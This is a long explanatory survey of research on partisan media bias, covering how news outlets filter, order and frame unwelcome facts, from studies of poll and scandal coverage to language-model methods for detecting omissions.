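CBS favoured Clinton and Fox favoured Bush, a difference that a shared preference for bad news cannot explain. ABC and NBC also favoured Clinton, though the strength of the statistical evidence varied. Fox's bias was statistically significant in the most tightly controlled of Groeling's three models.

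These percentages are relative, so the size of the coverage gap also depends on how often each network aired welcome polls. Suppose CBS aired 30 percent of welcome polls under Clinton, close to its overall rate in the earlier study. If it was 35 percent less likely to air unwelcome ones, it aired about 20 percent of those, a gap of 10 points. Of every 100 unwelcome polls, it would have omitted 70 anyway and another 10 because of slant. If Fox also aired 30 percent of welcome polls, it would have aired about 10 percent of the polls in which Clinton gained support, a gap of 20 points.

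Even when its bias was largest, Fox still aired some unwelcome polls. But approval polls are minor news, and a network can drop one unnoticed. Networks would find it much harder to ignore a president's impeachment, so poll coverage may overstate how much they filter major news.

### Unemployment figures

Official statistics provide another complete list of facts. For *Partisan Bias in Economic News*, Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder (2010) studied 101 American newspapers from 1996 to 2005. They used a keyword search to count each newspaper's articles about unemployment each month, then divided by the number of articles containing the word "and", a proxy for the total number published. They scored each newspaper's politics by which party's candidates it endorsed, adjusting for whether the candidates were incumbents or experienced challengers.

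Their test was whether newspapers reacted more to high unemployment when the president belonged to the party they opposed. In simplified notation, they estimated

nⱼₜ = αⱼ + ζₜ + βⱼUₜ + γⱼDₜ + φ(Uₜ × Dₜ × Eⱼ) + λ ln sⱼₜ + error

Here n is the share of newspaper j's articles in month t that concern unemployment, U is the unemployment rate, and D is 1 under a Democratic president and 0 under a Republican. E is the endorsement score, which is higher for newspapers that favour Democrats, and s is the newspaper's total output. The terms α and ζ account for permanent differences between newspapers and for months when other news displaced economic coverage. The terms β and γ allow each newspaper's coverage to respond differently to unemployment and to the president's party. The coefficient φ is negative if newspapers that endorse Democrats play down high unemployment under Democratic presidents,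 relative to newspapers that endorse Republicans.

Larcinese and colleagues found a statistically significant partisan difference in how newspapers covered unemployment. When unemployment rose by one percentage point, the most pro-Republican fifth of newspapers increased their coverage more under Clinton than under Bush, and the difference was about 10 percent of their usual number of unemployment stories. The most pro-Democratic fifth did the opposite, by about 7 percent. A newspaper that normally ran 50 such stories would therefore print four or five fewer after the same rise if the president was from the party it favored rather than the other party, though its readers would still see many.

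Other economic subjects gave less consistent results. Stories about inflation, which was low throughout the period, showed no partisan pattern. Coverage of the trade deficit showed a weak bias that was no longer statistically significant when the New York Times was excluded. Coverage of the budget deficit followed the politics of a newspaper's readers rather than its endorsements, but this result disappeared when the researchers used the previous quarter's deficit.

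They also looked at the Los Angeles Times over a longer period. Before 1965 it gave more coverage to high unemployment and inflation under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones, but after 1965 the difference disappeared. Otis Chandler, who was much less pro-Republican than his predecessors, had become publisher in 1960. California's voters had not shifted nearly as fast as the newspaper's endorsements, so the change probably came from the newsroom rather than the readers.

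These effects are small partly because of the sample. Most of the newspapers were fairly centrist, and Larcinese and colleagues excluded the conservative Washington Times because its endorsements were so extreme that it could have distorted the results. The sample therefore lacks the outlets most likely to filter heavily. The estimates also only compare the newspapers with one another, so they don't show which of them, if any, gave unemployment the right amount of attention.

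The method should work in other countries, but only if the government publishes honest figures. The large studies described here all cover American media, though *Framing and Agenda-Setting in Russian News* (2018), by Anjalie Field and colleagues, is a partial exception. It examines about 100,000 articles from Izvestia, a newspaper close to the Russian government. Izvestia mentioned the United States more often in the month after an economic downturn in Russia. This looks like an attempt to distract readers, but it does not show how much of the bad economic news the newspaper left out.

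### Political scandals

Scandals are a harder test because they damage a party more directly than a monthly statistic does. Puglisi and Snyder collected 32 of them from 1997 to 2007, 13 involving Democrats and 19 involving Republicans. They searched FBI and Justice Department records because newspapers would have omitted any scandals that editors had ignored. They included only financial scandals that had led to an official federal investigation or to severe punishment by a congressional ethics committee. They then counted articles in about 200 newspapers that mentioned the politician's name alongside words such as "indict", "bribe" or "corrupt".

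A newspaper whose endorsements were one standard deviation more Democratic than average gave 26 percent more coverage to Republican scandals than to Democratic ones. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between the Denver Post and the New York Times, or between the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post. Newspapers that endorsed Republicans gave more coverage to Democratic scandals. The difference was about as large in news articles as in editorials, so having separate news and opinion desks did not prevent it.

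Readers' politics were related to coverage only for local scandals. Newspapers sold in Democratic areas gave more coverage to scandals involving Republicans from the same state or district, but not to those involving Republicans elsewhere. The newspaper's own politics were related to its coverage wherever the politician came from. Puglisi and Snyder do not call either effect causal, because they compared different newspapers over one period and could not observe what happened when a newspaper's politics changed.

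Such a newspaper would therefore run about 100 articles about its own side's scandals for every 126 about comparable scandals on the other side. This ratio compares the number of articles, not the probability that a scandal is covered at all. On average, scandals made up about 2.5 of every 10,000 articles, so a newspaper that published 40,000 articles during a scandal would run ten about it. If it ran eight about a scandal on its own side, someone searching its archive would almost certainly find at least one.

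Slant can affect whether minor events get covered at all. Suppose a newspaper runs an average of one article about a small scandal on the other side and 0.8 articles about one on its own side. If articles appear at random, the chance of at least one is 63 percent for the first scandal and 55 percent for the second, a gap of 8 percentage points. The real gap could be wider, because Puglisi and Snyder suspect that editors find it easier to be selective when the politician is obscure or comes from another state.

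### Neutral articles on partisan websites

Scandals and approval polls are a small part of political news. Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced?*, tried to measure political coverage more broadly. They gathered 803,146 articles published in 2013 by 15 outlets, from the left-wing blog Daily Kos to the right-wing site Breitbart, and used software to pick out the 14 percent that concerned American politics. They hired 749 people online to rate 10,502 of these, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen. Their main analysis used ratings from people who could not see which outlet had published the article.

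Budak and colleagues had raters judge whether an article was positive, neutral or negative towards Democrats, and separately towards Republicans. They combined the answers into a score from −1 (strongly favoured Democrats) to 1 (strongly favoured Republicans). The New York Times averaged −0.05 and Fox News 0.11. Fox's news reports averaged 0.03 and its opinion articles 0.28. About 70 percent of the Times's news reports were neutral, 20 percent leaned left and 10 percent leaned right. Even among Fox's opinion articles, 31 percent were neutral and 6 percent leaned left.

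Outlets showed their slant mainly by criticising the side they opposed. Conservative outlets treated Republicans about as centrist outlets did but were much harsher on Democrats, and liberal outlets did the reverse. Coverage of both parties was negative on average except at Daily Kos and Breitbart, so slanted outlets also published a fair amount of criticism of their own side.

Fox and the Times also chose similar subjects. The correlation between the shares of coverage they gave to different topics was 0.83. Scandals were the main exception, and the only topics on which coverage varied significantly with slant across the outlets.

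| Share of political articles | New York Times | Fox News |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic scandals | 4% | almost 10% |
| Republican scandals | 4% | 1.5% |

The full collection contains about 44 political articles a day from Fox's website. If 1.5 percent of them concerned Republican scandals, Fox published about 240 such articles over the year, a small share of its output but a considerable amount of text.

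However, the table does not show how many scandals each party had. Democrats may have had more in 2013, when a Democrat was president. If so, the Times's even split would be a sign of filtering. If the numbers were equal, only Fox was filtering.

The high correlation between topics is also weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. The Courier and the Sentinel could each devote a tenth of their articles to the economy and still report different figures. A rater who reads one article cannot see what its author left out, so a calmly written report that omits the most damaging number may well be rated neutral. Budak and colleagues provide good evidence that partisan websites publish a lot of text without an obvious political tone, but much less evidence about whether each site reported the facts that hurt its side.

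### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Even a small difference in coverage could matter if people rely on one outlet. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested this in a 2020 experiment. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN or MSNBC, then invited them to take paid surveys. Participants reported watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92 percent identified as Republicans, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022).

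Broockman and Kalla chose at random among households willing to watch CNN for money. *Changing the channel*, in Yale Alumni Magazine, reports that they paid 304 people $15 an hour to watch and left another 459 to carry on as usual. The payments ran from August 31 to September 25, 2020. Participants had to pass quizzes about the programmes to be paid, and Picot reports that they answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly. They watched nearly six hours of CNN a week. Nobody told them to stop watching Fox, according to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, but the experiment reduced how much of it they watched.

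The researchers also analysed what the networks broadcast that month. CNN spent much more time on Covid-19 and the integrity of the coming election, while Fox concentrated on race and protests. Fox was far less likely than CNN to cover Trump's failures in handling the pandemic, and CNN was far less likely than Fox to cover his diplomatic success with the Abraham Accords.

Comparing rival networks partly solves the problem of not knowing which facts an outlet could have reported. If CNN reports a true fact, Fox could have reported it too. But the comparison misses facts that both networks ignored. A large difference in coverage also does not show which network was further from a reasonable amount.

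After four weeks, the people paid to watch CNN differed from the control group on several questions. They were:

- 10 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden's supporters were happy when police officers were shot
- 11 points less likely to say that the president should focus on violent protesters more than on the coronavirus
- 13 points less likely to agree that many more police would be shot by Black Lives Matter activists if Biden won

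They were also less likely to believe that Trump's campaign was taking significant precautions against the virus at its rallies, or that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots. They knew more about the candidates' positions.

Some political attitudes also changed. Support for voting by post rose, and ratings of Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale of how warmly people feel towards someone. Participants' agreement that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad fell by 0.2 standard deviations. Their opinion of CNN, their party identification and their views on race, climate change and policing did not change, and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted in November.

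*Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of Broockman and Kalla's 2025 article in the Journal of Politics, reports that viewers learned about the topics CNN covered and that their attitudes on those topics became more moderate. These results count against the idea that committed partisans reject whatever a hostile outlet tells them.

It is less clear how much of this was due to filtering. CNN's presenters also interpret the news and argue about it, and the experiment couldn't separate the effects of these. Some of the survey questions were also about predictions or judgements rather than established facts, such as whether more police would be shot under Biden or whether the virus mattered more than the protests. The questions about Trump's rallies and the candidates' positions are better evidence that viewers had been missing information.

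There is little sign that the experiment had a lasting effect on viewers. The first follow-up survey began three days after the payments ended, when the programmes were still fresh in participants' minds, and participants then went back to Fox. A later survey could not distinguish the effect of forgetting what they had seen on CNN from the effect of watching Fox again. Kalla concluded that most viewers "want to really just watch the side that makes them feel good."

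When Kalla said on CNN that the network also filters, the host Brian Stelter accused him of "both-sides-ism". The coverage of the Abraham Accords shows that CNN underplayed a success for Trump, but it doesn't show that CNN and Fox filtered equally. Showing that would require a fair list of facts that hurt each side. CJR rejected the equivalence, citing a survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, about eight false statements on Covid-19. Among people who trusted Fox, 36 percent believed or were unsure about at least four of the statements, while at least a third of those who trusted CNN believed none. But people who already held false beliefs may have been drawn to Fox, so the survey doesn't show how much Fox contributed to those beliefs.

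The experiment paid Fox viewers to watch CNN but not the reverse, so it does not show how much CNN viewers would have learned from watching Fox. Broockman and Kalla had money for one treatment group, and with Trump in office they chose to study the network that supported the president.

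## Which facts a story includes and where it puts them

The Courier and the Sentinel both covered the jobs report, so counting stories would show little difference between them. They differed in which figures they included and which they put first. Researchers study these choices by comparing articles about the same event. Most of this work covers American political news.

### Events that help or hurt an article's side

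Zou and colleagues built a dataset called PAC from 152 pairs of articles published between 2012 and 2023. Each pair covers one story, with one article from the left and one from the right. A program marked every event, meaning any word for something that happens, such as "signed" or "opposed". Six students then labelled the events, with two students working on each article. They followed four steps:

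1. Read both articles and decide where each one falls between left and right.
2. For each event, identify who acts, whom the action affects, and any other important person, party or law.
3. Decide whether each of these belongs to the left, the right or neither, and whether the author makes it look good or bad.
4. Label the event partisan if it helps the article's own side, counter-partisan if it hurts that side, and neutral otherwise.

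The program found 25,876 events, of which the students labelled 6,432 partisan and 2,079 counter-partisan. On average, an article had about 21 events that helped its side and seven that hurt it. If both articles in each pair had reported the same events, the two totals would have been roughly equal, because an event that helps one article's side hurts the other's. The three-to-one ratio is therefore evidence of slant, though part of the imbalance may come from how writers presented events rather than which ones they chose.

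The more ideological outlets included far more partisan events than counter-partisan ones, while moderate outlets had a more even mix. Outlets with more web traffic tended to be more balanced (the correlation between traffic and imbalance was −0.35), which fits the idea that large outlets avoid driving away part of their audience.

One of the labelled articles, from the right-leaning New York Post, is about a lawsuit by migrants whom Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had sent to the island of Martha's Vineyard. The article defends DeSantis but quotes California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, who wrote that he was "horrified" by images of migrants used as political props. The students labelled "horrified" as counter-partisan because it makes DeSantis look bad. Zou and colleagues think the writer included it to show how Democrats had responded. Some of the Post's readers may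 have enjoyed Newsom's outrage, so a counter-partisan event is not always a concession.

The students often disagreed about individual events. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32. It rose to 0.43 for whether a sentence contained any partisan or counter-partisan event, because they had often picked different words in the same sentence. Sometimes they gave an event opposite labels and both readings were reasonable. But they agreed 90 percent of the time on which article was further to the left, so PAC's averages are more reliable than its label for any one event.

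Counter-partisan events were more likely than partisan ones to appear in both articles of a pair. This was especially true of left-leaning articles, where the right had also reported most of the counter-partisan events. Right-leaning articles contained more counter-partisan events that the left had not reported. Zou and colleagues suggest that left-leaning outlets may care more about newsworthiness. Another possibility is that right-leaning writers more often quote opponents to attack them, as the Post may have done with Newsom.

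### True details that slant a story

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) studied what outlets add to a story. Its dataset, BASIL, covers 100 events from 2010 to 2019, each reported by Fox News, the New York Times and the left-leaning Huffington Post. The researchers defined informational bias as tangential, speculative or background information that sways readers' opinions of someone in the news. Lexical bias comes from loaded wording, which an editor could replace without changing the facts. Of the 1,727 biased passages that annotators marked, 72 percent were informational, and almost half of those were inside quotations.

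In March 2019, for example, all three outlets reported that Democratic presidential candidates were calling for the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Fox added that several candidates had used petitions on the subject to collect supporters' email addresses. This detail makes the candidates look opportunistic here, though it would be unremarkable in an article about campaign methods.

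Annotators found it hard to tell useful background from biased detail, and some marked policies they disliked as negative bias. To settle disagreements, they checked whether another outlet had included the same information, and if one had, they treated it as probably relevant. The rule is sensible, but it can lead annotators to mark an important exclusive as bias. If only the Sentinel reported that the labour force had shrunk, annotators following the rule would have no reason to treat that fact as relevant.

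Most facts that only one outlet reports are neutral. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) used 1,907 stories, each with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. They had a language model answer the same question from each article separately, then split the answers into about 71,400 facts. About 66 percent appeared in more than one answer, 27 percent appeared in only one and were neutral, and 7 percent appeared in only one and were biased. They kept only questions that every article could fully answer, so the full articles probably overlap less than the answers do.

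### Inferring an article's leaning from its choice of events

If outlets choose events that suit their side, a program should be able to work backwards from the events to the side. Liu and colleagues designed one that does this without anyone labelling the events for it:

1. Group articles that cover the same story.
2. Break each article into events of the form "who, did what, to whom".
3. Match events across articles. Two events count as the same if their verbs are synonyms and at least 40 percent of the words overlap in both the "who" and the "to whom". The program would match "the central bank raised interest rates" with "the bank lifted its interest rates".
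4. Record which article each event comes from, how far down it appears, and whether one, several or all of the articles include it.
5. Have one part of the program, the extractor, select 30 percent of an article's events as the most revealing.
6. Have a second part, the predictor, guess the article's leaning from those events alone.

Training adjusts both parts to maximise

Σ E[log q(y | m ⊙ x)]

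Here x is the list of events in an article and y is its true leaning. The extractor produces m, a list with a 1 for each event it keeps and a 0 for each one it drops, so m ⊙ x contains only the kept events. The probability that the predictor assigns to the true leaning is q. E averages over the extractor's possible selections, and Σ sums over all the training articles. Suppose the extractor keeps the missed forecast and the business tax from the Sentinel's article, and the predictor assigns a 90 percent probability to the article favouring the opposition. The logarithm of q is then −0.11. If the extractor keeps only the bureau's announcement and the probability is 50 percent, the logarithm is −0.69, so training favours the first selection.

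Liu and colleagues also made the extractor less likely to choose events that both sides had reported, and pretrained the program on about 250,000 political articles. They measured its performance with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of its guesses that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

| Test articles | One article at a time | Comparing articles, all events | Final program, 30% of events |
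|---|---|---|---|
| Later articles from AllSides, a site that rates outlets' politics | 64 | 88 | 92 |
| BASIL | 55 | 69 | 71 |
| 50 articles on a school shooting and abortion, 2022 | 46 | 84 | 89 |

Comparing articles produced a large gain, but some of it may come from the design of the last two tests, where every pair contains one left-leaning and one right-leaning article. A program that has learned this only needs to identify which of the two leans left.

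The program was much worse at identifying the partisan events themselves. It scored 34 on the 50 articles, compared with 29 for random guessing. It can therefore detect fairly reliably that an article leans right, but it can't identify which facts make it do so.

Human annotators labelled 828 partisan events in those 50 articles. Of these events, 98 percent of those in left-leaning articles were absent from the matching right-leaning article, and 95 percent of those in right-leaning articles were absent from the matching left-leaning one. These shares may be too high if the count relied on word matching, which misses paraphrases. In one case, word matching failed to connect a report that Biden "delivered" an address with another that he "made an emotional appeal". Still, when Liu and colleagues deleted the partisan events, the program's predictions worsened more than when they deleted the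 same number at random.

### Comparing what outlets say about the same names

Matching millions of articles story by story is difficult, so Chen, Bruno and Roth (2023), in *Towards Corpus-Scale Discovery of Selection Biases in News Coverage*, compared sentences that mention the same two names. They used 1.8 million English-language articles published in 2020 by 519 outlets around the world. For each pair of names, such as Donald Trump and the FBI, they collected each outlet's sentences that mentioned both. They hid the names and used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers representing the context around them. They then averaged each outlet's lists to represent how it typically discussed the pair.

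They then measured how far left-leaning and right-leaning outlets diverged, on a scale where zero means the two groups' averages have the same distribution. The mean among the 100 most common pairs was 0.39. The pair of Trump and the FBI scored 1.40, and Iran and the United States scored 1.42. Joe Biden and Kamala Harris scored 0.07, so outlets on both sides mentioned them together in similar contexts.

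A classifier using the 20 most common pairs sorted 41 outlets it had not seen before into left, centre and right with an F1 of 78. When Chen and colleagues scored one organisation's ratings of outlets' politics against another's, the F1 was only 82, so the classifier could hardly have done much better. But the method covers only subjects that both sides discuss, and a high divergence does not show which facts either side left out.

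### Early and late paragraphs

An editor can also keep an unwelcome fact but put it lower in the story. In July 2022 China announced that its economy had grown by only 0.4 percent in the second quarter. The state news agency Xinhua led with growth of 2.5 percent for the first half of the year and gave the quarterly figure after that.

Studies of American articles disagree on how common this is. In PAC, both sides placed partisan events slightly earlier than other events. Left-leaning articles had more of their counter-partisan events near the beginning, while right-leaning articles had more of theirs near the end. Zou and colleagues suggest that right-leaning outlets worry more about driving readers away. The difference could also arise because their writers more often follow the convention of ending with a reply from the other side.

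Liu and colleagues found that right-leaning articles had more partisan events in their later parts, while left-leaning articles spread them evenly. They sampled only 25 stories on two issues, so PAC's larger sample deserves more weight. In BASIL, loaded wording was concentrated in the first quarter of articles, but informational bias was spread throughout. Someone looking for unwelcome facts would therefore need to read whole articles from either side.

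### When a headline and its article disagree

Only 40 percent of news readers go beyond the headline, according to *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a paper on training people to recognise clickbait. In two experiments, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) found that a headline can also affect those who read on (*The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*).

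Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes an experiment at the University of Western Australia in which 51 students read invented stories about burglaries and deaths from natural disasters. In each story, the rate had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much more over the long term. Half the students saw a headline that matched the main point, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate". The others saw one that was true but misleading, such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up". Students who saw the matching headlines later answered 58 percent of questions about the stories correctly, compared with 46 percent for the others.

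According to a New Yorker article quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), readers of the factual stories noticed the mismatch between headline and text and still drew sound conclusions, so their reasoning suffered less than their memory. With opinion articles, the headline did not affect memory but could affect readers' judgement of the subject. The researchers tested this with articles that gave equal space to experts and to much less credible sources. Big Think's example is an article on genetically modified food with two opposing headlines, one of which warned of long-term health risks.

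Ecker and colleagues argue that a headline shapes how people interpret the article and that readers struggle to correct this first impression. If so, a reader who finishes the Courier's article may still remember the fall in unemployment better than the 20,000 new jobs. But the samples were small, and students are less divided over burglary statistics than over a president. A committed opponent of the government might remember the 20,000 figure wherever the Courier put it.

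The second experiment came closer to testing paragraph order. Another 47 students read crime reports that included a photograph of someone involved. When the headline and first paragraph focused on the criminal, students rated photographs of victims and prosecutors less favourably. Because the headline and first paragraph changed together, the experiment does not show how much the paragraph alone mattered.

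### How well current models detect omissions

The detection scores from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. On PAC, the best model scored 20 out of 100 for finding counter-partisan events, while ChatGPT scored 10 and random guessing scored 8. Newer work often asks directly what an article has left out. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) expresses this as a subtraction:

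c = I − d

Here, I is the set of important statements about an event, d is the set of statements in one article, and c is what the article leaves out. A model has to obtain I from somewhere, compare it with the article, and decide whether the missing statements matter.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text alongside a copy with parts removed and asked what was missing. They did badly, although a simple program could have solved the task. Models have improved since then, but a perfect score would not prove that they can find omissions in news, because the test covers only literal deletions, not missing evidence or context.

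*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of medical notes written by AI, discusses a likely cause, which is that language models direct attention to pieces of text and a gap has no text to attend to. In AbsenceBench, inserting a marker at each gap recovered much of the lost performance, but someone checking a news article does not know where the gaps are. In the medical study, an automated search for better instructions found a more practical method, which was to list what the note should contain and check for each item. An editor could do the same with a list of facts from rival outlets.

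Models do better when they have the complete article and are asked whether its headline and picture mislead. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 cases, half of them misleading.

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Flagged previews that were misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 42% | 89% |
| Same size, with step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 69% |
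| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 76% | 96% |
| 8-billion model with special training | 88% | 84% |

These results would be worse in ordinary use. Li and colleagues removed many borderline cases by keeping only those on which two other AI models agreed. Misleading previews may also be less common in practice than in the test. If ten in every hundred previews misled readers, the specially trained model would catch about nine of them but wrongly flag another 14 previews.

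An omission is harder to find when only the article is available, though occasionally the figures reveal it. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes an article in the conservative-leaning German newspaper FAZ about a survey on the public broadcaster ARD. FAZ highlighted in a subheading that 22 percent of respondents considered ARD left-leaning but left out the 19 percent who considered it conservative. A careful reader could have noticed that the percentages did not add up. The German Press Council reprimanded the newspaper.

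Most omissions leave no such clue. In *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026), three AI agents debated whether sentences were biased. The method scored 83 out of 100, close to the best specially trained system. It gives no weight to a claim of bias unless the agent can support it with words from the text, which prevents invented accusations but also makes it hard for an agent to report a missing fact.

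*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds related articles from the previous three days and asks a language model what the target text omitted and why. Adding this to a standard misinformation detector raised its F1 from 71 to 75 on English posts and from 79 to 84 on Chinese ones. However, when a language model made up the missing context instead of taking it from real articles, the English score still reached 73 or 74, so more than half of that improvement did not depend on real coverage. The test also measured how well the system identified false posts, which gives little evidence of whether the omissions it listed were correct.

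Lai and colleagues tested the comparison of facts more directly, using GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, to decide whether two articles contained the same fact. It agreed with the human consensus 83.7 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 83.5 percent of the time. They used a different model to judge whether a fact that only one side reported was biased. Its kappa with the annotators' combined verdict was 0.45, compared with about 0.35 for a single annotator against the others. Models can therefore list the facts that one article contains and another lacks about as well as people can, and they agree with people about which differences amount to bias about as well as another person would. People's judgements of bias are inconsistent, though, so a better model would not necessarily produce a more trustworthy list.

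Like the comparison of CNN with Fox, these methods miss any fact that every outlet ignored. Where the government controls all the large outlets, researchers would also need foreign coverage or original documents.

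## How wording, blame and sourcing change what a reported fact seems to mean

The Russian ruble fell sharply on December 15, 2014. The state-controlled channel NTV reported that "Western currencies gained in value at breakneck speed". Amos (2014), in *Russian Media Downplay Extent of Ruble Crisis*, quoted the report and called such wording "a popular sleight of hand". The report was accurate, because the dollar rises against the ruble whenever the ruble falls against the dollar. But the wording suggested something had happened in the West, when the trouble was in Russia.

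An outlet can report an unwelcome fact in full and still limit the damage. The Courier could put the 20,000 new jobs in its headline in any of these ways:

| Device | Possible headline |
|---|---|
| Blaming outsiders | Foreign tariffs hold job growth to 20,000 |
| Comparing with something worse | Employers add 20,000 jobs while neighbouring economies shrink |
| Attributing the fact to a distrusted speaker | Opposition leader complains of "only 20,000" new jobs |
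| Surrounding the fact with praise or attack | Government that ended the recession adds another 20,000 jobs |

A reader could get the figure from any of these headlines, but the wording affects whether the reader believes it, thinks it is bad and holds the government responsible.

### Blaming outsiders

In *How Autocrats Manipulate Economic News*, published in the Journal of Politics in 2019, the political scientists Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal studied how Channel One, Russia's largest state-controlled television network, assigned blame. They collected 305,061 news reports from the channel's online archive, covering January 1999 to July 2016, and explained their methods in an essay for the Comparative Politics Newsletter.

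The first test compared Channel One's reports with changes in the Moscow stock index, the ruble, the oil price and consumer prices to see whether the channel hid bad economic news. Any outlet should cover big changes more than small ones. On a graph of coverage that runs from very bad news on the left to very good news on the right, an outlet that treats both alike will produce a U. If it hides bad news, the left side will be lower, making a J. Many Western outlets produce a reversed J, because bad news attracts a larger audience.

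Rozenas and Stukal found no detectable censorship of bad economic news on Russia's Channel One. In the Stats and Stories interview *How Autocrats Use Statistics*, Rozenas said this was the project's biggest surprise, because they had planned to use Russia to demonstrate their new way of measuring censorship. He thinks the channel reported this news because viewers knew what food cost and whether their neighbours could find work, so they would have noticed if it were missing. He said the channel did hide street protests and official corruption, which people in other cities could not easily check.

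To measure blame, Rozenas and Stukal proposed showing short passages to people hired online and asking whether each passage reports good or bad news, and to which person or institution it attributes that news. They found that Channel One attributed about 25 percent of good economic news to President Vladimir Putin. The share of bad news it attributed to him over 17 years was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The channel attributed a larger share of bad news than of good news to foreign powers. It blamed other Russian officials for some bad news, but gave them credit more often.

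Some of this blame was surely fair, since Russia depends on oil exports and does not control the world oil price. But oil prices also rise for reasons outside Russia, so an even-handed channel would have credited foreign causes for much of the good news. The evidence of slant is the difference between how the channel explained good and bad news. According to the 2019 article, this difference grew around elections and protests.

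A report can also pass the test for censorship and still mislead. The day after the NTV report, Channel One's 6 p.m. bulletin covered the ruble as its second story, and the presenter said the currency had reached "historic lows". But a table on the screen showed the central bank's official rate of 61.15 rubles to the dollar when the market rate had passed 71.94. Amos reported that the item cited experts who thought the ruble might recover within days, and that it ended with the claim that the battle for the currency had only begun. A viewer would have learned that the ruble had fallen, but the table made the dollar look about 15 percent cheaper than it was.

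### Comparing with something worse

A government can also look better if its media report more bad news from other countries. Adıgüzel (2025), in *Propaganda during economic crises*, calls this "reference point adjustment". He used machine learning to classify 700,000 articles from two major Turkish newspapers and an online outlet over two and a half years. During an economic crisis in Turkey, pro-government outlets increased their coverage of foreign economies by 48 percent, and their negative coverage of those economies rose by 83 percent relative to that of opposition outlets.

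Foreign economies might have been doing badly at the time, but opposition outlets could have reported that too. The additional stories could all have been true.

Some Turkish outlets went further and presented bad figures as good news. Al-Monitor (2019) cites their coverage of inflation, which rose from 11.92 percent in 2017 to 20.3 percent in 2018, the highest rate since the governing party came to power in 2002.

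The evidence from Russia is less direct. In *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News*, Field, Kliger and colleagues (2018) found that in years when Russia's GDP was lower, a larger share of Izvestia's articles mentioned the United States at least twice (correlation −0.83). The main exception was 2008, when Russia's GDP was at its peak but the American financial crisis and presidential election were major news.

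To see which change came first, the researchers estimated

C(wₜ) = αC(wₜ₋₁) + βC(rₜ₋₁)

Here w is how often Izvestia mentioned the United States in a month, r is the Russian stock index, and C is the percentage change from the previous month. The estimate of β was −0.35, so if the index fell by 10 percent, mentions of the United States would be about 3.5 percent higher the next month than they would otherwise have been. Changes in the index two months earlier had no significant effect, and changes in coverage did not predict changes in the index.

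Economists call this relationship Granger causality, which means that past values of one series help predict another. A common cause could still explain it. New American sanctions, for example, could push down Russian share prices and then lead Izvestia to publish more news about the United States for weeks. The effect is also small, so it is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign.

Field and colleagues also looked at how Izvestia portrayed the United States. Starting from hand-labelled English articles, they built lists of Russian words for 14 kinds of framing, including morality and security. After the stock market fell, articles about the United States used more words connected with terrorism and hostile countries. The researchers read a sample of these articles and found three recurring themes, which were barbaric American military action, threats to Americans, and the weakness of American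 weapons. They argue that such stories make Russia look like a safer home. But they chose articles that already contained the security words, so the sample doesn't show how common these themes were.

### Attributing a fact to a distrusted speaker

Readers judge a statement partly by who makes it. In the Daily Beast's article on the December 2026 jobs report, for example, a White House spokesman gave the figure of 1.2 million new private-sector jobs, so readers who distrust Trump could easily dismiss it as spin. The figure would have been just as accurate if the reporter had stated it herself.

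The same device works for criticism. *Framing the Fray* (Chebrolu, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2025) quotes a headline from Republic World, an Indian outlet that strongly supports Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party. The headline described Modi's five years in office as "most traumatic", but attributed this view to Manmohan Singh, a former prime minister from the rival Congress party, so Modi's supporters would expect the criticism.

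Naming the speaker is also good journalism, since a reporter who repeated Singh's opinion without attributing it would mislead readers. Attribution becomes a way to weaken a fact when the outlet could have confirmed it but instead reported it only as an opponent's claim.

Outlets can also choose which source to put first. In April 2025 a second child died during a measles outbreak in Texas. This was awkward for the Trump administration because its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was a longtime critic of vaccines. *You're Not Gonna Believe This* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2025) prints the Fox News and CNN articles side by side. Fox wrote in its headline that a child "with measles" had died, while CNN wrote that a child had died "of measles". In its first sentence, Fox cited the federal health department, which said the exact cause of death was unknown. CNN began with records obtained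 by the New York Times that gave the cause as "measles pulmonary failure", then quoted an official who said the cause was "still being looked at."

Both articles reported 481 cases in Texas. CNN added that experts thought the case counts were probably far too low. Fox cited government data showing that measles kills one to three of every 1,000 infected children. Fox's readers learned about the death but had more reason than CNN's to doubt that measles had caused it.

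### How CNN and Fox News support their claims

Mor-Lan and colleagues wanted to know whether such differences were typical. They collected about 476,000 articles from the two outlets' websites, containing 16.5 million sentences. The articles date from February 2020 to June 2022 and from September 2023 to June 2025. The outlets often cover different subjects, and an article about a film needs fewer experts than one about a virus, so the researchers matched articles by their headlines:

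1. Use a language model to turn each headline into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Compare it with every headline that the other outlet published on the same day.
3. Give the article the highest similarity score from these comparisons.
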